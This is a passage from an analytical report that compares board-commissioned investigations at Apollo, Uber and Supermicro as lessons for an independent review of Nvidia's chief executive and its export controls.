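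Readers could also judge Dechert's methods. Its lawyers had to answer four broad questions, including whether Black and Apollo had described the relationship accurately in public, and the committee did not restrict the lawyers' work. They reviewed more than 60,000 documents, collected text messages from Black's phone and interviewed over 20 people. One former employee of Black's family office refused to talk to them.

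Paul, Weiss, the law firm that represented Black personally and had previously worked for Apollo, helped Dechert collect the documents and reach the witnesses. Dechert wrote that Paul, Weiss had cooperated fully and agreed to provide every category of document requested, but a lawyer who represents the subject of an investigation has an obvious reason to leave things out. Apollo deserves credit for publicly disclosing this arrangement when it could have kept it quiet.

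Dechert also relied heavily on Black's own account of what he had believed. It could check payments against bank statements but had few ways to test his explanation that he had thought Epstein's 2008 conviction concerned a single incident. Kim will have the same difficulty establishing what Jensen Huang knew or suspected about Alice Huang. He should make clear in his report which conclusions are based on documents and which on Jensen Huang's account.

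Apollo had less to lose by publishing than Nvidia does. The facts mostly concerned Black's private finances, while a detailed report by Kim could help prosecutors, regulators and shareholders build a case against the company. Some of the relevant evidence is also classified. These are good reasons to leave things out, but they don't justify publishing nothing. Nvidia could disclose the questions Kim had to answer, which records he searched and how many witnesses refused to be interviewed. Dechert identified many of its witnesses only by their roles, and Kim could protect Nvidia's employees the same way if the descriptions were vague enough.

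Black lost his job as chief executive even though the report cleared him of any part in Epstein's crimes. Bloomberg's *Apollo Investors Are Left Waiting for Results of Epstein Probe* had reported that some clients were pausing their dealings with the firm until they knew the outcome. On the day Apollo published the memorandum, it announced that Black would retire as chief executive by the end of July but stay on as chairman. Perlberg (2021), in *Leon Black gives up CEO role at Apollo*, describes this as Black's own plan to repair the firm's reputation without completely letting go of the firm.

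In March 2021 Black gave up the chair as well, and Jay Clayton, a former head of the SEC, replaced him, according to City AM's *Apollo chairman Leon Black quits following review into his ties*. Apollo's clients could take their money elsewhere while they waited. But Nvidia's customers can't easily do without its chips, and the investors who spoke up in November mostly wanted Huang back, so its board has felt much less outside pressure to be strict.

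Later investigators have questioned Dechert's total of $158 million. In 2025 Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who had spent years examining the payments, put them at $170 million. Black had also paid the US Virgin Islands $62.5 million in 2023 to settle potential claims connected with Epstein, which is not an admission of wrongdoing. Outsiders could test Dechert's total because Apollo had published it, but OpenAI's summary gives them almost nothing that specific to check.

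Uber published its lawyers' recommendations without their findings. Covington & Burling (2018) describe an investigation that included more than 200 interviews and searches of databases holding over three million documents. Their first recommendation was that Uber's board consider giving some of Kalanick's responsibilities to other executives. Readers could infer that the lawyers thought he had too much power, but they couldn't learn how he had used it.

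Uber's board adopted all of Eric Holder's recommendations on Sunday, June 11, 2017, according to Reuters' *Uber Board Adopts All Recommendations From Eric Holder Investigation* (2017). Uber released them that Tuesday, and Kalanick announced an indefinite leave the same day, according to Fox Business' *Uber Holder report*. He resigned a week later after several large investors demanded it. Those investors had board seats and contacts that the public lacked, so they may have known what the lawyers had found, but Uber's drivers, customers and most of its employees did not.

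The recommendations to Uber included an independent chair and a way for compliance staff to take serious problems to a board committee without going through the chief executive. Nvidia has already adopted a version of both. Nvidia's process was also better in one respect, because its independent directors chose Kim themselves, whereas Uber hired Covington nine days before its board created the committee to oversee the work.

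Kim could use Covington's method for hearing from nervous employees. The firm had consultants run anonymous online focus groups with a large sample of Uber's American staff. Similar groups at Nvidia might reveal whether salespeople felt able to raise doubts about a customer, and nobody would have to criticize Huang under their own name. The comments would give Kim an idea of which sales to examine, though they would not prove anything about a particular sale.

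In 2019 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, announced that it had found reasonable cause to believe that Uber had permitted a culture of sexual harassment and retaliation. Uber paid $4.4 million to settle. This supports the 2017 decision to make sweeping changes, but the two investigations cannot be compared in detail without the findings.

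Covington's mandate covered only Uber's workplace. In November 2017 Kalanick's successor revealed that the company had concealed the theft of data on 57 million people a year earlier. The lawyers had no particular reason to look for a data breach while investigating harassment, which is a good argument for Kim's wider mandate.

### Supermicro's late accounts and its export review

Nvidia's directors have most to learn from Supermicro, whose lawyers reviewed export controls and found nothing wrong. Supermicro's auditor, EY, raised concerns about governance, transparency and internal controls in late July 2024. The board recruited Susie Giordano, an experienced lawyer, as the only member of a special committee, according to Supermicro's *Form 8-K* (2024). EY resigned in October, before she had finished, because it was no longer willing to rely on what Supermicro's managers and audit committee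 told it.

Giordano had an advantage over every Nvidia director because she had made no earlier decisions about the people she was investigating. But she was her committee's only member, so no other member could challenge her. A Delaware judge warned in 1985 that a director who serves alone on such a committee must be above reproach.

On December 2, 2024, Supermicro announced that Giordano had found no evidence of misconduct by management or the board. She also concluded that the tone at the top on rehiring former employees was appropriate and that the facts did not support EY's resignation. Liang remained chairman and chief executive throughout, and he signed the filing that reported the result. Data Center Dynamics noted that the company's annual and quarterly reports were still overdue. Supermicro filed the annual report in February 2025, about six months late, and disclosed material weaknesses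 in it. Nvidia's delay will be much shorter if it files by December 9.

Giordano's lawyers spent more than 9,000 hours on the review and her forensic accountants another 2,500. They collected over nine million documents and interviewed 68 people. They examined 52 sales to check when Supermicro had recorded its revenue, but only 11 export transactions, all of which EY had pointed out. They also relied partly on earlier work by other lawyers the company had hired. They saw no evidence that anyone at Supermicro had tried to evade export controls or knew that its products might be diverted.

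In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, another of Supermicro's co-founders, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers containing advanced AI technology to China, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, notes that by the prosecutors' account the scheme was already running while Giordano was investigating. Liaw was a director at the time, so if the charges are true, a participant in the scheme sat on the board that received her reassuring conclusions.

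Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in March 2027. One of the other men, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Sun's plea makes it much harder to rely on Giordano's finding about exports, even though she described only the evidence her team had seen. The plea does not establish that Liaw was guilty or that Giordano was careless.

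Her review also covered nine people who had resigned after an accounting investigation in 2017 and later returned to Supermicro. She judged the decision to rehire them reasonable. Liaw was probably one of the nine, since he resigned in that period and came back as a consultant in 2021, but the company did not name them.

Kim should therefore choose for himself which of Nvidia's sales to examine, starting with the customers and countries where diversion is most likely. A list from PwC or the compliance staff would mostly contain the transactions that already worried them. He should also test Nvidia's earlier checks before relying on them. Huang told the House that Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed had found no sign of smuggling, but prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the conspirators set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors. To rule that out at Megaspeed, someone would have to match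 serial numbers to the sales records and confirm that the machines worked.

Nvidia director Stephen Neal's firm, Cooley, advised Giordano, though nothing published suggests that Neal worked on her review. Kim is already looking into Ajay Puri's relationship with a former Supermicro sales leader. If this leads him to Supermicro's exports in 2024, he may have to ask how thoroughly Cooley examined them, and Neal should not be supervising him if he does.

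After the charges, Supermicro investigated again. Two independent directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu, hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson. On August 20, Supermicro (2026) announced that they had found no evidence that any "current member of senior management" had known of the alleged scheme. Liaw had left in March, so the finding does not cover him. The company also reported that it had not directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties. That does not rule out large-scale smuggling, because smugglers usually buy through a company that looks legitimate.

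Supermicro's announcement did not mention that authorities in Taiwan had detained four of its employees for questioning the month before, or that a federal grand jury had subpoenaed the company in June. Bernstein analyst Mark Newman told Gerut that the company had basically said "nothing to see here." No published evidence connects the detentions with the Taiwan shipments that Nvidia is reviewing.

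Supermicro's directors were also slow to carry out their own decisions. In November 2024 they adopted all of Giordano's recommendations, including an immediate search for a new finance chief, but David Weigand still had the job twenty months later. If Nvidia's board promises to adopt everything Kim recommends, shareholders should ask for a deadline for carrying it out.

### Limits of the comparison

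These five cases cannot show what usually works, because they were chosen from famous companies whose investigations produced enough documents and news coverage to study. Hardly anyone outside a company would hear about a board that quietly cleared its founder, rightly or wrongly. Three of the five founders gave up their jobs during the investigation or soon afterward, but that does not mean Huang has a 60% chance of leaving.

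The founders also had very different amounts of power over their boards. McMahon could replace WWE's directors whenever he liked. Apollo's founders had special voting shares, which the firm promised to abolish when Black stepped down (Spector and Oguh, 2021, *Leon Black step downs as Apollo CEO after review of Epstein ties*). Kalanick had about 16% of Uber's votes, according to an investor's 2017 lawsuit, and his allies had more. Altman owned no shares in OpenAI, which a nonprofit board controlled, but he was back within days because the staff and investors wanted him.

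Like Altman, Huang gets little formal power from his stake. A founder can also have influence over the directors. Nada Kakabadse, the governance professor, told the Associated Press that it is not unusual for American technology bosses to fill their boards with allies. That influence can't be measured from a list of shareholders, so it is hard to compare how free the six boards were.

Uber and OpenAI were private companies when they investigated. They had no quarterly reports to file with the SEC and no publicly traded shares that could fall on the news, so they could choose what to disclose and when. WWE and Supermicro were public, so they are better guides to Nvidia's reporting duties. But both are far smaller than Nvidia, and investors did not see either company's future as important to the whole stock market.

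None of the five investigations began with reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted the founder. Supermicro's lawyers looked into chips reaching China, but they could check sales records and emails. Kim also has to deal with an allegation based on intelligence that the government may never show him. The other boards also didn't have to decide how far to trust assurances from an administration whose president was publicly asking for the founder's return.
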